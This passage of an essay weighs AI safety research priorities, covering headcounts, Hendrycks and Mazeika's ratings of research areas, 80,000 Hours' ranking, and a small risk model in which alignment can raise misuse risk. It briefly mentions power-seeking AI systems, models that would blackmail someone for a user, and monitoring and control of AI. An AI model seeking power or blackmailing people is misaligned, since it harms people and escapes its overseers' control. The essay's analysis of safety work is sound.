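The choice of what to count can therefore change the answer more than a thousandfold, well beyond the hundredfold gap that 80,000 Hours looks for in a ranking. An analyst who counts only the specialised work should also lower the tractability figure. That correction would reduce the apparent neglect of hostile AI and errors more than it would for misaligned AI, because most work on hostile AI and errors takes place outside AI safety.

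Headcounts also go out of date quickly. In 2026 Anthropic reassigned more than 100 model-builders to safety and security work, a large number compared with the 600 technical researchers in the 2025 count. AI agents make headcounts harder to interpret. If each of 1,000 researchers directs agents that do the work of nine more people, the field has the effort of 10,000 people. A newcomer with the same agents still adds one part in 1,000, so for that person the field is as neglected as before. But a donor who pays for one more researcher's salary and no agents adds only one part in 10,000.

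### A ranking of research problems

Hendrycks and Mazeika's 2022 guide includes a table that rates research problems in four broad areas of AI safety on importance, neglectedness and tractability. The last column here is not from their paper.

| Area | Purpose | Dangers it can reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Help systems withstand attackers and unusual situations | Tampering, misuse and errors |
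| Monitoring | Detect malicious use, hidden functions and unexpected goals | All three types |
| Alignment | Make the AI itself less dishonest or less inclined to seek power | Misspecified goals and other misalignment |
| Systemic safety | Reduce dangers in the wider world, such as malicious uses of AI and poor decisions | Mainly hostile design and misuse |

Hendrycks and Mazeika rated areas of research, most of which help with more than one type of danger. For example, a program that detects unusual behaviour could reveal a bug, a hacker or a model pursuing a strange goal. If the three types had separate scores, an analyst would have to divide the credit for that program among them or count it three times.

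They also warned that a safety project can backfire if it makes AI more capable, and wanted researchers to improve the balance between safety and general ability. DeepMind's advice to reduce mistakes by making systems more capable carries more of this risk than a method that improves safety without adding much general ability.

The ratings are now out of date. A neglectedness score from 2022 can't reflect the people and AI agents that have since joined the field. Tractability has also changed, because researchers can now study misbehaviour in models that act on their own. Kutasov and colleagues say that Claude 4, released in 2025, was the first model family whose alignment Anthropic assessed during training.

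### 80,000 Hours' current list

80,000 Hours ranks whole problems by where one more person would do the most good, given what everybody else is doing. Its first three core problems are now power-seeking AI systems, extreme power concentration and engineered pandemics, which its guide describes as nearly tied. Catastrophic AI misuse is on a separate list of emerging priorities, along with s-risks and the moral status of digital minds. When 80,000 Hours revised that list in 2025, it described these problems as more speculative but said they could become critical as AI develops.

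The order is based on scale, neglectedness and solvability. Power-seeking AI comes first because people may build very powerful systems before they can control them, and the result could be as bad as extinction. Power concentration is close behind because a small group might use AI to entrench its rule with little chance of recovery, and hardly anyone works on preventing this. Engineered pandemics are easier to prevent, since many of the necessary defences are already familiar.

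80,000 Hours spreads deliberate harm over several entries, so its list doesn't imply that malice is a minor danger. A dictator's secretly loyal army belongs under power concentration, a terrorist's virus belongs under pandemics, and the entry for catastrophic misuse mainly covers new kinds of weapon that AI could help people create. An analyst who put all these cases under one heading might well rank that heading above power-seeking AI.

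80,000 Hours doesn't include ordinary errors on its list. The list's criteria suggest why, since most errors do limited damage and companies already pay people to find them. But it hasn't published a calculation showing that one more safety engineer in a hospital or power company would do less good than one more alignment researcher.

The order also depends on 80,000 Hours' wider views. It expects artificial general intelligence to arrive soon and change the world enormously, gives great weight to future generations, and is willing to back work that may achieve nothing. It says AI-related problems would stand out less to someone who rejected these views. Someone who cared only about people alive today, but still expected transformative AI by 2030, could plausibly keep AI and pandemics at the top.

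The charity is "pretty sure" that its ranking is wrong in some ways, and it doesn't want everyone to work on the top problem. It thinks a person might achieve 100 times as much in a job that suits them better. An engineer who has tested medical devices for 20 years might therefore do more good by preventing errors in hospital AI than by starting again as a junior alignment researcher, even if misalignment is generally the more pressing problem.

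### When reducing misalignment makes misuse easier

Scoring each danger separately means assuming that work on one doesn't affect the others. That assumption is wrong if Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are right that alignment can make misuse easier. If only one group has a very powerful AI system that reliably follows orders, that group could dominate everyone else. If many people have such systems, any of them could try to dominate the rest.

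They regard this as a trade-off whose size depends on the method and the circumstances, and they name three kinds of work that could reduce the danger from aligned AI:

- **Robustness** makes a system harder to manipulate, so that a criminal can't talk it out of its safeguards.
- **Control methods** restrict and monitor what a system can do, and some of the same restrictions can stop a person from using it to do harm.
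- **Governance** limits what the people in charge can do with AI, for instance by requiring several people to approve dangerous actions.

The training that Kutasov and colleagues describe may also avoid part of the conflict. A model that has learned to explain why blackmail is wrong should be less willing to blackmail someone for a user, although their experiments didn't test this. But the developer writes the constitution and could write a different one, so such training protects better against bad users than against a bad developer, who is the greater worry in a coup.

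A simple calculation shows what the conflict does to the scores. Let *a* be the chance that the most powerful AI obeys its operators. Let *t* be the chance that a disobedient AI causes a catastrophe, and *m* the chance that the operators of an obedient one use it to cause one. Then:

total risk = (1 − a) × t + a × m

Suppose *a* is 50%, *t* is 40% and *m* is 10%. These figures are invented. Each row after the first shows the effect of one project.

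| Project | Risk from disobedient AI | Risk from operators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 5% | 25% |
| Alignment raises *a* to 60% | 16% | 6% | 22% |
| Control lowers *t* to 32% | 16% | 5% | 21% |
| Governance lowers *m* to 5% | 20% | 2.5% | 22.5% |

The alignment and control projects each reduce the risk from misalignment by four percentage points, but the alignment project also raises the risk from misuse by one point. An analyst who looked only at misalignment would rate the two equally. If *m* were higher than *t*, the alignment project would increase the total risk.

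Success on one problem also changes the value of work on the other. If alignment research raised *a* to 90%, the same governance project would remove 4.5 percentage points of risk instead of 2.5, because the AI would be much more likely to obey its operators, so their intentions would matter more. The control project would remove 0.8 points instead of 4. Funders therefore have more reason to pay for governance if they expect alignment to succeed, and for control if they expect it to fail.
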